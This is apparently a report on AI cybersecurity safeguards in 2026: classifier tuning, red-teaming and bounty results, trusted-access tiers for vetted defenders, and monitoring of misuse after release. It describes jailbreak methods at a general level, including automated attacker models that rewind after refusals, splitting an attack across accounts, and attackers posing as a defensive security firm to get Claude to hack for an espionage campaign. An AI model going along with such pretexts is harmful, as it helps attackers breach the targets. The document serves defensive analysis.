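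In biology, by contrast, Anthropic loosened the safeguards after launch. The original classifier blocked almost everything on the subject, which let Anthropic release the model weeks or months earlier than if it had waited for a more precise one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company then narrowed the classifier, which is trained on data produced from a written set of rules that Anthropic calls a constitution. Staff rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85%. People can now ask Fable 5 about their lab results, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

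A reduction that large shows how broad the first classifier was. It also suggests that other developers can launch with a broad filter, as long as they refine it while people use the model.

In September, Anthropic relaxed the rules on security work for Fable 5.1. The model may now search source code for vulnerabilities for any user, but it may not search compiled programs, the form in which most software reaches its users. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. That is true of the appointment software, whose code only the company can read, but attackers can also read open-source code, and a hospital may want to check a device whose maker won't share the code. The rule is still a reasonable compromise, because Fable 5.1 continues to block the next step, turning a flaw into an exploit.

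Fable 5.1 also blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5 had, though more than Opus 5 did. Anthropic measured this on samples of real traffic, and the comparison depends on a language model's judgement of which sessions were purely defensive. On most interfaces, Fable 5.1 still fell back to Opus 4.8 for security requests, rather than to the newer Opus 5. Opus 4.8 was the safer choice because Opus 5 had turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits in 52.4% of Anthropic's trials.

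OpenAI matched its safeguards to each model's rating. It later released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and rated both High for cybersecurity, one level below Astra. Both use the safeguards OpenAI had built for their GPT-5.6 predecessors.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the page for the November release, lists the same price for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, so customers need approval for the less restricted Mythos 5.2 but don't pay more for it. On a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened, which suggests that they now reduce performance very little on that kind of work. Anthropic's comparison table gives cybersecurity scores only for Mythos 5.2.

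## Testing the safeguards before release

Fable 5's safeguards flagged nearly all the ExploitBench runs, but nobody was trying to get past them. Attackers will try, so before a release developers organise red-teaming, in which authorised testers try to defeat the safeguards to find their weaknesses.

Good testers can usually get around a model's safeguards eventually. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, the UK AISI found a way around every system it tested, although its testers were taking longer to do so. Anthropic thinks completely ruling out jailbreaks is probably impossible. It aims to make them so slow and costly to find that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. A safeguard test therefore has to measure how much work a jailbreak takes, how much it unlocks, and how well the jailbroken model still performs.

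Suppose a thief uses a jailbreak to get a public model to write a script that collects patients' records from the clinics' appointment software. If the jailbreak works for nothing else, it is narrow, and the thief needs another one to attack a bank. A universal jailbreak works on many forbidden requests without anyone redesigning it for each one. If its finder publishes it, thousands of people can use it.

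A jailbreak can also make the model less capable. If an attacker gets past the safeguards but the script the model writes doesn't run, the attacker has gained little. OpenAI first checks how much prohibited work a jailbreak gets the model to do, then tests the jailbroken model on ExploitBench to see how much of its ability remains.

Testers must choose tasks that the model could do without safeguards. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose tasks that two older, weaker models could usually complete, such as exploiting a known flaw or writing ransomware. If Fable 5 failed, it was probably because of the safeguards rather than a lack of skill.

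### Old attacks and automated attackers

The simplest way to test safeguards is to replay jailbreaks that worked on earlier models. OpenAI tried these and systematic variations of them on Astra, and none produced a working exploit on ExploitBench. This is good evidence that the old jailbreaks no longer work, but it provides little evidence about new ones.

Developers look for new ones by using other models as attackers. Anthropic gave a version of Opus 4.7 without safeguards up to 400 turns to get a target model to complete a short hacking task. Whenever the target blocked it, the attacker could go back to an earlier point and try something else. It succeeded on 73% of the tasks against the ordinary Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. Anthropic considers the 5% a minor weakness because some of the tasks were simple and dual use. But it had trained Fable 5's classifiers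 on attacks from its own automated attackers, so the classifiers may do less well against an unfamiliar attacker.

OpenAI searched for new jailbreaks in Astra, and one measured part of the search took roughly 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running a single A100 chip for almost 23 years. That figure counts only the computing for Astra, not for the attackers. The search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI added countermeasures and was still testing them when it released the model.

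The GPU-hours show how hard OpenAI searched for jailbreaks. To judge how much effort a jailbreak takes, readers would also need to know how many the search found and how widely each one worked, but OpenAI published neither.

### Testers with extra visibility

OpenAI's testers could read Astra's reasoning and the confidential rules behind its safeguards, while an ordinary attacker sees only the answer or the refusal. Four outside firms had less access than OpenAI's testers, but they were told which layer had blocked each attempt. This extra information makes weaknesses easier to find, so when these testers fail, it is stronger evidence that the safeguards work than when ordinary attackers fail. None of the four firms found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which cover how much a jailbreak unlocks and how much of its ability the model keeps.

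The UK AISI had even deeper access when it tested OpenAI's biology safeguards in 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the institute could read the monitoring models' reasoning and have individual safeguards switched off to test the others. OpenAI also suspended its account bans for the testers. Over several months, the institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports and attacked the safeguards again after OpenAI strengthened them. Some weaknesses came from how OpenAI had configured its products, which let harmful content through unchecked, and testing the classifiers alone would have missed them.

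By the end of testing, the institute needed sophisticated methods to find a universal jailbreak, and its attempts set off so many flags that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account. This result is more useful than a pass or fail because it gives some idea of how hard an attack would be.

Government testers also found a universal jailbreak in an earlier version of Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the company responded by redesigning the system instead of only fixing that flaw.

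### The bounties for Fable 5

In a bounty, the developer pays people who break the safeguards. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic announced that testers in a bounty had found no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours, but the system card shows that they spent those hours attacking a different model.

Anthropic ran two contests with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks. In the public one, participants attacked Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had fitted with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. They had made about 100,000 attempts by 5 June, and Anthropic estimated the 1,000 hours from that number. The average is 36 seconds per attempt, so many were probably quick tries. Two jailbreaks succeeded, both narrow and both on simpler tasks. In the smaller, private contest, participants attacked Fable 5 itself, and none of their 2,000 submissions was a successful jailbreak.

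Unlike real attackers, participants couldn't automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic acknowledges these limits, and also that the probe it trained for Opus 4.8 is not identical to Fable 5's.

Tests by outside specialists give a better idea of how much effort it takes to bypass the safeguards. Trajectory Labs, a red-teaming firm, got Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in Firefox despite its safeguards. It had developed the method on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. It also spent about five days looking for a universal jailbreak and didn't find one. Another firm, 10a Labs, tried for about 20 hours to get help with ransomware and failed.

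### The UK AI Security Institute's partial progress

The UK AISI tested the final launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of an attack. They could not reliably get it to finish a long task, but they were still improving the method when Anthropic released the model.

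This doesn't necessarily contradict the bounty, in which 1,000 hours produced only two narrow jailbreaks. The bounty required participants to complete whole tasks, while the institute also reported answers to single questions. The institute's testers were specialists, and an hour of their work can't be compared with an hour of quick tries.

The institute cautioned that its result doesn't measure how robust Fable 5 is compared with other models, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks. The result is still the most worrying one from before the launch. Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", and these experts had made real progress in less than three days. Anthropic released the model before anyone knew whether the experts would succeed.

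On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. That is somewhat reassuring, although the public had been unable to use the model for most of the time since its launch.

### Refusal rates and repeated attempts

In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. The 95% confidence intervals, 88.4–94.4% and 53.9–64.1%, are far apart, so chance doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI tested each model without its classifiers, so the complete system should stop more requests.

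The comparison favours Astra, because OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts to get past earlier models. But half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so Astra's high score is unlikely to come only from recognising attacks it had seen in training.

Astra still gave in to about one request in twelve, and an attacker can try more than once. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, independent of the others. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is:

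1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

The table shows how quickly small chances add up.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Real attempts are not independent, because repeating a failed prompt may never work, while someone who learns from each refusal may do much better than the rates in the table. The developer can also limit attempts. If it closes the thief's account after ten, a 1% chance of success per attempt gives the thief only a 9.6% chance overall, unless they can open new accounts. A low success rate per attempt therefore offers much better protection when somebody is watching for repeated failures.

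For this reason, the success rate over a series of attempts is more informative than the rate per attempt. In another OpenAI test, attackers could adjust their approach after each answer, and the model passed only if it withstood every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models. Gray Swan used a similar measure for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios with Astra, compared with 27.0% with Sol.

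### What "none found" supports

The same mathematics applies when every attack in a test fails. If 2,000 independent attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/2,000, or 0.15%. At that rate, an attacker would still have an even chance of success after about 460 attempts. So the private bounty on Fable 5 is good evidence that the safeguards have no easy jailbreaks, but much weaker evidence that they would stop persistent attackers, who may also try things that no participant thought of.

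Whether anyone has found a jailbreak also depends on what counts as one. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Amazon researchers found a bypass that led to the model's suspension, and Anthropic classed that bypass as minor.

The result of a safeguard test can depend heavily on how the developer interprets it, as the September tests of Fable 5.1 show. Trajectory Labs tested the model for about 74 hours, sent over 6,500 requests and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that in one case the model had only found and fixed a flaw, which its rules allow, and that in the other ten it had answered requests that were each permissible on their own. Four of those ten ended in a working exploit, but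 only because a second, weaker model supplied crucial parts.

Anthropic's interpretation is reasonable if the weaker model could have done about as well by itself. Anthropic expects that it could have, but doesn't report testing this. If the weaker model needed Fable 5.1's help, the four cases are evidence of a real weakness, even though no single answer broke the rules.

Anthropic also changed its headline claim, from no universal jailbreak in June to no "critical severity" jailbreak in September. Critical is the top level of a scale that Anthropic has proposed, and its example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to find and easy to use. A universal jailbreak that only experts could find might therefore fall outside the September claim. Trajectory Labs did not find a universal jailbreak either, but it was a single firm working for 74 hours. Its result is evidence that a casual user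 would be unlikely to find one, but much weaker evidence about what a state could find in months.

### Who pays the testers and what outsiders can check

Bounty participants earn money by breaking the safeguards, so they have a strong incentive to report what they find. Contracted firms' incentives are more mixed, because they also want the developer to hire them again. OpenAI values its four firms' experience from earlier launches, but a long relationship can make a firm reluctant to disappoint its client. There is no sign that Trajectory Labs held back, since it reported 11 breaks. Anthropic, which had an interest in releasing the model, then decided to discount them.

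The UK AISI, a government body, can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the institute did not get Mythos 5.1, and the system card for that model and Fable 5.1 describes no safeguard tests by the institute. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June update. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong", but it gives no figures from their tests. The company has promised US government testers early access to future models and their safeguards.

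An independent reader can check which model the testers attacked, how many attempts they made and what counted as a success. For example, comparing the announcement with the system card shows that testers spent the 1,000 hours attacking a different model. Repeating the tests is harder, because developers keep most of the tasks, transcripts and successful jailbreaks private. OpenAI also keeps its full safeguards report internal because it contains details that could help attackers.

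Outsiders can run their own tests on a public model. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. It found that both models resisted most attacks, but that the overall figures understated the remaining weakness. The requests covered ten categories of harm, so the study did not specifically test the cyber safeguards. A panel of three AI models decided which attacks had succeeded, and AI judges can mistake a useless answer for a dangerous one.

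## Giving vetted defenders fewer restrictions

Public models usually refuse to write the working exploit that the appointment company's tester needs. Developers run trusted access programmes for such users. The developer finds out who the users are and what work they do, then gives them a version of the model with fewer restrictions for that work. How safe this is depends on how well the developer vets people and keeps track of them afterwards.

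### From application to removal

To apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, the appointment company's tester would sign in to an online portal, link the company's Claude account and submit an application, according to Anthropic's help centre. OpenAI accepts applications from organisations on behalf of their teams, and from individuals who verify their identity.

An identity check shows that the tester is a real person, but not that their employer does honest security work. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, which sets out the terms of Google's scheme, describes background checks on each organisation's security history and record of ethical operations. These checks favour established organisations, because a two-person security firm may have no record to examine. A state might also get through them by setting up a front company and building a record for it.

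Approval covers only certain work. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) lists finding vulnerabilities, analysing malware, taking compiled programs apart and checking patches as approved uses. OpenAI still blocks credential theft, techniques for staying hidden in a network, and attacks on other people's systems. It also requires applicants to make formal legal statements, called attestations. An applicant could still lie, but a false statement gives OpenAI clear grounds for ending access.

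The developer then has to make sure only the approved person uses the account. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required individual members to use a hardware security key, a small device that responds only to the genuine website, so a thief who tricks a member into typing a password on a fake page still can't log in.

Anthropic is also requiring members of its basic tier to switch from API keys to a phishing-resistant login by 15 December, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a Korean summary of the rules. A program sends an API key to identify itself, so anyone who copies the key can use the account.

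Monitoring continues after approval. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data, and a customer that normally has a zero-retention arrangement can set up a separate workspace for this. Anthropic can then investigate suspicious work later, but its servers may also hold details of unpatched flaws in the appointment software.

Cycode, a security company that joined the programme, explains that Anthropic adjusts only its blocks on dual-use work. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, stay blocked. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) says members accept closer surveillance in exchange for models without their filters, which overstates what they get.

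If a member's activity looks risky, OpenAI can monitor the account more closely, block more requests, withdraw advanced cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. The milder steps are useful because an immediate ban could cut off a defender during an incident.

### OpenAI's tiers from February to November

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot programme on 5 February 2026, when its strongest cyber model was GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) argued that defenders should get its models first because many developers would soon offer models with similar capabilities, some with open weights. In April, the company was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to *Scaling Verified AI Access for Cyber Defenders*, a summary of its announcement. Users in higher tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused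 fewer security requests.

By May OpenAI offered three levels of access, which it illustrated with a publicly known flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. The standard version of GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for the flaw. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but refused to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive model, built a tool for attacking the live site and tried it on a local copy. The request didn't show whether the user had permission to attack that site, so at this level OpenAI relies heavily on good vetting.

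In June, OpenAI gave an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber to only about 30 partners, CyberMaterial reported. Many defenders still faced high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

On 10 August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two access tiers. Daybreak Blue gave defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the separate safeguards that screen cyber requests, but the model could still refuse because of its own training. Daybreak Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained to refuse less.

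OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it had rated only High, three days after announcing that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* argues that the two decisions were consistent because OpenAI's framework concerns how capable a model is, not who gets to use it.

That is a fair reading of the framework, but a model's danger also depends on how readily it helps. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol on ExploitBench under the standard limit of 300 turns, and it was also worse at finding and reporting vulnerabilities. A thief would still prefer it because it refuses so few requests.

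GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, is more capable as well as more permissive. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reports that it outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox and to build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) notes that Sol had exploited 166 with the same harness. These figures come from OpenAI, but Mozilla classified the Firefox flaws as high severity.

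OpenAI rated the model Critical and released it first to selected Red customers, and it planned to give the rest access over the following weeks. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This matters because a model that rarely refuses may do more damage when it strays from its task.

### What the completion figures measure

OpenAI tests how many security tasks its models complete at each level of access. The last column of the table covers a separate set of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits, bypassing logins and gaining higher privileges on a machine. A dash means that neither OpenAI's August announcement nor Astra's system card gives a figure.

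| Model and access | Proof-of-concept exploits | Authorised attack simulation | Advanced requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 5% | 8% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 90% | 66% | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 2.4% | 7.4% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, Blue | 92% | 76.9% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | – | – | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | – | – | 95.0% |

Blue makes a large difference to ordinary defensive work. Under it, Astra almost always writes the kind of script the appointment company's tester wanted. Both models also completed every task that involved finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities.

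The exploit column seems to measure willingness more than skill. With Blue access, Sol and Astra score almost the same, although Astra is much better at attacking difficult targets. A score of 92% therefore doesn't mean Astra can exploit 92% of the flaws a defender might give it.

OpenAI regards the 3.5% as a sign that Blue still blocks work outside its purpose. One request OpenAI published was for a tool to get past the Mac password store's prompts and decrypt cookies from the Chrome browser. Sol refused under Blue, and GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. Criminals can use stolen cookies to take over accounts, but a company that has hired people to attack its own systems may want them to test for this.

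It is less clear why Astra completes 76.9% of attack simulations but so few advanced requests, since both involve offensive techniques. The reason may be that the simulation tasks describe an authorised test, while OpenAI calls the advanced requests "arbitrary". If so, Blue responds partly to a convincing description of the work, which a thief with a stolen account could also write.

These figures don't measure whether OpenAI approved the right people or whether those people kept to their approved work. OpenAI could raise every number in the table just by loosening the model further. Few defenders could use the 92% version at first, and in November OpenAI was still expanding what Shao describes as early testing of Astra through Blue.

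### Access to Mythos 5 and Google's models

Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to the organisations in Project Glasswing. Its separate Cyber Verification Program let security professionals use its weaker Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks, at no charge. In August, Anthropic added Mythos 5 to its code-scanning product, Claude Security, and announced that partners' security tools would get it later, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

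In October, Anthropic replaced the two programmes with a single one that has three tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system with its owner's permission, requires Red Team Access. Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and the strictest checks. All three tiers included Mythos 5.1, which until then only some verified US organisations could use, and Anthropic has since added Mythos 5.2. Higher tiers get the same models with fewer safeguards, whereas OpenAI reserves its specialised cyber models for Red.

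Google launched its Fairwind Program on 2 September with more than 650 partners. The programme gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). At first, it centred on Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a relatively cheap model that works with CodeMender, Google's tool for finding and fixing flaws. Shao reports that by November, Google was also offering vetted defenders a much stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, without cyber guardrails.

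| | OpenAI Daybreak | Anthropic's programme | Google Fairwind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can individuals join? | Yes | Defense Access only | No, only organisations |
| Account security | Hardware keys for individual members | Phishing-resistant login and no API keys for Defense Access by 15 December | Phishing-resistant login for each user |
| Record of use | OpenAI monitors use | Anthropic must be able to retain data | Organisations must track employees' use |
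| Access through other companies | Approved partners may use the models for customers | The two lower tiers, on supported platforms | Partners may not share or resell access |

Google's terms allow the fewest intermediaries between the company and the user. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms reach more defenders, but both companies have to trust more intermediaries.

### Stolen accounts, insiders and contractors

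OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes both stolen accounts and approved users who go beyond their permitted work. The risk of a stolen account grows with the number of accounts, just as the risk of a jailbreak grows with the number of attempts. If, for illustration, each account had a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year, independent of the others, the chance of at least one theft would be about 5% with 50 accounts and 63% with 1,000. If hardware keys cut the risk per account to 0.01%, the chance with 1,000 accounts would fall to 9.5%, so better security can offset much of the risk from adding members. Real thefts aren't independent, because one break-in at a security company could expose all its accounts at once.

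A hardware key doesn't help against an insider, who already has one. An employee of an approved company could use the model to attack a former employer's network, or let a friend use it. Google's rules limit access to internal security teams and require the organisation to track what its employees do. These rules work only if somebody reads the records and revokes access for people who change jobs.

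The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview in April involved both an insider and a contractor. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member of the group that gained access worked for a company that did contract work for Anthropic. The group guessed the model's online location from knowledge of Anthropic's past practices, which had leaked in a breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up. Tom's Hardware reported that the worker used their own access to get in and then gave colleagues access to the model.

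The group had reportedly used the model continuously since its release, and still had access when Bloomberg published its report. The group had not used the model for cyberattacks. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the access was confined to the contractor's environment and had not affected Anthropic's systems, according to SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*. That is some reassurance about the company's other data, but the group had still gained the access to the model that it wanted.

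Even careful vetting of its Glasswing partners would not have helped Anthropic catch people who never applied. Contractors need the same controls as customers. If each person has to log in separately, knowing the model's address isn't enough to get in. The developer can then spot unfamiliar users by comparing the people using the model with its list of approved users.

Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks may build OpenAI's models into security products and services, The Next Web reports, citing Axios. OpenAI vets the partner, but the partner usually knows the final customer better. Companies that serve many users can attach an identifier to each user's requests, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole company. However, the identifier is optional, and OpenAI relies on the company to supply it correctly.

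### Defenders who are left out

A vetting process that requires an established organisation and a security team works badly for small defenders. Under Anthropic's rules, a freelance penetration tester can get Defense Access as an individual but not Red Team Access, even though penetration testing is their job. The appointment company could apply as an organisation, but it may not have staff who can keep the model in an isolated environment and check its findings.

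Partners can fill some of this gap. OpenAI says its Daybreak partners find and validate flaws, simulate attacks and help customers fix what they find. If the appointment company can afford to hire such a firm, doing so may be safer than running a permissive model itself.

The developers also offer money and staff. OpenAI committed $10 million in credits in February, and its *Daybreak* now advertises $1 billion for defenders. Anthropic (2026) started a programme in October that sends engineers to the operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks. Google's charity has funded 35 clinics that provide free security help to more than 1,250 US hospitals, school districts and local utilities. The engineers and clinics may help the smallest organisations more than credits do, because a water utility with no security staff has nobody to use the model.

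### Government influence over admission

The US government has also affected who gets access. In late June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to trusted defenders, while Fable 5 remained restricted (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). The same month, OpenAI limited Sol to 20 partners that the government had approved.

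Governments may know things a developer doesn't, such as which security company is a front for a foreign intelligence service. But they can favour their own agencies and allies, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a decision about access was made for security or political reasons. Defenders abroad are especially likely to lose out. A hospital in another country may run the same vulnerable software as an American one but wait longer for the tools to check it.

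About 100 security researchers argued in an open letter that the restriction on Fable 5 took the best models away from defenders without removing any real risk. Whether it removed any risk depends on what attackers could get elsewhere, but the loss to defenders is hard to dispute. Restoring Mythos 5 to a vetted group helped only the defenders in that group.

### Broad access or a small group

OpenAI argues for broad access because flaws are spread across far more software than a few dozen large companies maintain, and the people who know a program best often work for small firms or volunteer. If attackers will soon have similar models anyway, each month these defenders wait for access shortens their head start. The Next Web calls this a reasonable but unfalsifiable bet, because nobody can prove that the developers opened access at the right time.

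A small group limits the risk of a vetting mistake, which can do serious harm. An impostor who gets access to GPT-6 Cyber has a model that builds kernel exploits and seldom refuses. A developer can also supervise 50 organisations much more closely than 5,000. A small group makes sense when the developer relies mainly on knowing who its users are, as Anthropic did before it had safeguards for a general release. Even then, Anthropic planned to extend access to many more organisations for specific defensive tasks.

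The better choice depends on the tier. Broad access is easier to justify in Blue than in Red. The completion figures suggest that defenders can do most of their work with Blue's permissions, while the model still refuses nearly all advanced requests. In Red, GPT-5.6-Cyber completes 95% of those requests. However, even the Blue version of Astra writes exploits readily, and OpenAI rates Astra Critical, so there is good reason to expand Blue slowly too.

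To decide how fast to expand access, a developer needs to know how often approved users misuse it. OpenAI's August announcement gives completion rates, but not how many applicants the company had rejected or accounts it had removed. Publishing both numbers for each tier would give outsiders some evidence of whether misuse rises as the programme grows.

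## Monitoring use after release

A thief who fails the vetting can still use the public model and ask for an attack in pieces. To steal the clinics' patient records, for example, the thief could use one account to ask for a program that downloads a numbered list of web pages, a second to ask how to add random pauses so that the program doesn't overload the server, and a third to ask for help sorting a file of names and birth dates. Web developers make requests like these every day, so a classifier that checks each conversation separately has no good basis for blocking any of them.

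OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes the risk that a user could combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools. OpenAI therefore assesses risk at the level of whole operations and campaigns.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking group that divided its espionage into separate streams. One broke into networks, another mapped foreign governments' systems, and a third searched security products for unknown flaws. Saved files carried target lists and stolen passwords from one session to the next. Two of the operators were undergraduates, and their research on security products could have passed for a student project if nobody had connected it with the break-ins.

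Linking requests helps because a suspicious combination is much rarer than its parts. Suppose that each of the thief's three requests comes from 5% of innocent accounts in a month, independently of the others. Among a million innocent accounts, 50,000 make any one of the requests, but far fewer make all three:

1,000,000 × 0.05³ = 125

The true number would be higher, because someone who builds websites is likely to make several of these requests. Reviewers would still have far fewer accounts to check. But the thief used three accounts, and each looks like one of the 50,000. The developer has to notice that one person is using all three, perhaps because the accounts share a payment card or were used to work on the same unusual file.

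### From a signal to a ban

The first sign of misuse may come from a classifier, an investigator tracking a known group, or someone outside the company. Anthropic found one Russian propaganda operation after a tip from All Eyes On Wagner, a project that investigates the Wagner mercenary group.

When an account reaches a set risk threshold, OpenAI may give it a deeper automated review and, in certain cases, a manual one. A human reviewer can confirm real misuse and dismiss false positives. For example, the appointment company's tester might make the same three requests as the thief in one afternoon, but a reviewer who reads the whole record may see that the tester was working on a copy of the company's own software.

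OpenAI also acts against dual-use work if an account shows signs of malicious intent or moves steadily towards something harmful. It can respond with the same measures it uses for vetted defenders, from closer monitoring to a ban. The milder measures suit doubtful cases, because a legitimate tester may lose only an afternoon's work if OpenAI mistakenly makes the model stricter, whereas a mistaken ban could hold up a whole security test. However, a real attacker keeps access to the model for as long as OpenAI uses only the milder measures.

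A ban doesn't always keep an attacker out. Anthropic found that people running influence operations hid their identities by using foreign phone numbers, rotating accounts and going through third-party services. Investigators therefore try to learn how a group works so they can recognise it when it comes back under another name.

Stolen API keys are harder to deal with, because the account belongs to an innocent customer. The attacker's work is billed to the customer and appears under the customer's name. The developer has to notice that the traffic doesn't fit that customer, then get the key cancelled without disrupting the customer's business.

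Finally, the developer can warn others. Anthropic shares what it learns with authorities, other companies and victims. It also publishes technical traces, such as the addresses of attackers' servers, which defenders can look for in their records. Sharing matters because one developer rarely sees an entire operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) notes that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages, along with ordinary websites and social media accounts. If only one developer bans them, they can continue with another's model.

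### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a spying campaign in which its model Claude did most of the hacking. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) credits the investigation to the company's Threat Intelligence team, which looks into real cases of misuse.

Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They broke into some of these targets, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). The law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack* that the attackers got past the model's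 safeguards by pretending to be a security firm running defensive tests. Claude couldn't check that story, and a classifier has the same difficulty with the appointment company's tester.

Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies and other companies. It also added classifiers for this kind of misuse and started developing tools to detect it earlier, as The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports.

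The Hacker News dates the campaign to mid-September, two months before the announcement. That doesn't establish how long the attackers had been at work when Anthropic noticed them, but some of the break-ins had already succeeded by then, so monitoring ended the campaign too late to protect its first victims.

The 80–90% estimate that Bengio and colleagues cited comes from this intrusion, although they did not count the intrusion as an attack that an AI system had carried out from start to finish. The percentage is based on Anthropic's own records, and it is a better measure of how much labour the attackers saved than of how dangerous they were.

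### What the 2026 threat reports found

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts that its automated safeguards and investigators had found breaking its rules on cyber activity. Of these accounts, 67.3% had used AI to make attack tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). These figures don't measure how many accounts Anthropic missed, and the people using those accounts may have been more careful.

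For its September report, Anthropic chose notable rather than typical cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The table lists five of the cyber operations.

| Who Anthropic says was behind it | Scale | Timing Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|
| Russian state-linked spies | More than 20 organisations targeted, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | No overall duration |
| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Data from about 200 organisations, taken through one software provider | About three weeks of attacks with one stolen API key |
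| The Chinese-speaking group with the two students | Roughly 50 organisations targeted | More than a dozen possible zero-days found in one month |
| One French-speaking political activist | 42 targets, with access to at least 14 | A month of attacks on stolen keys |
| A Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies attacked, in search of an unreleased Claude model | About four days for those attacks |

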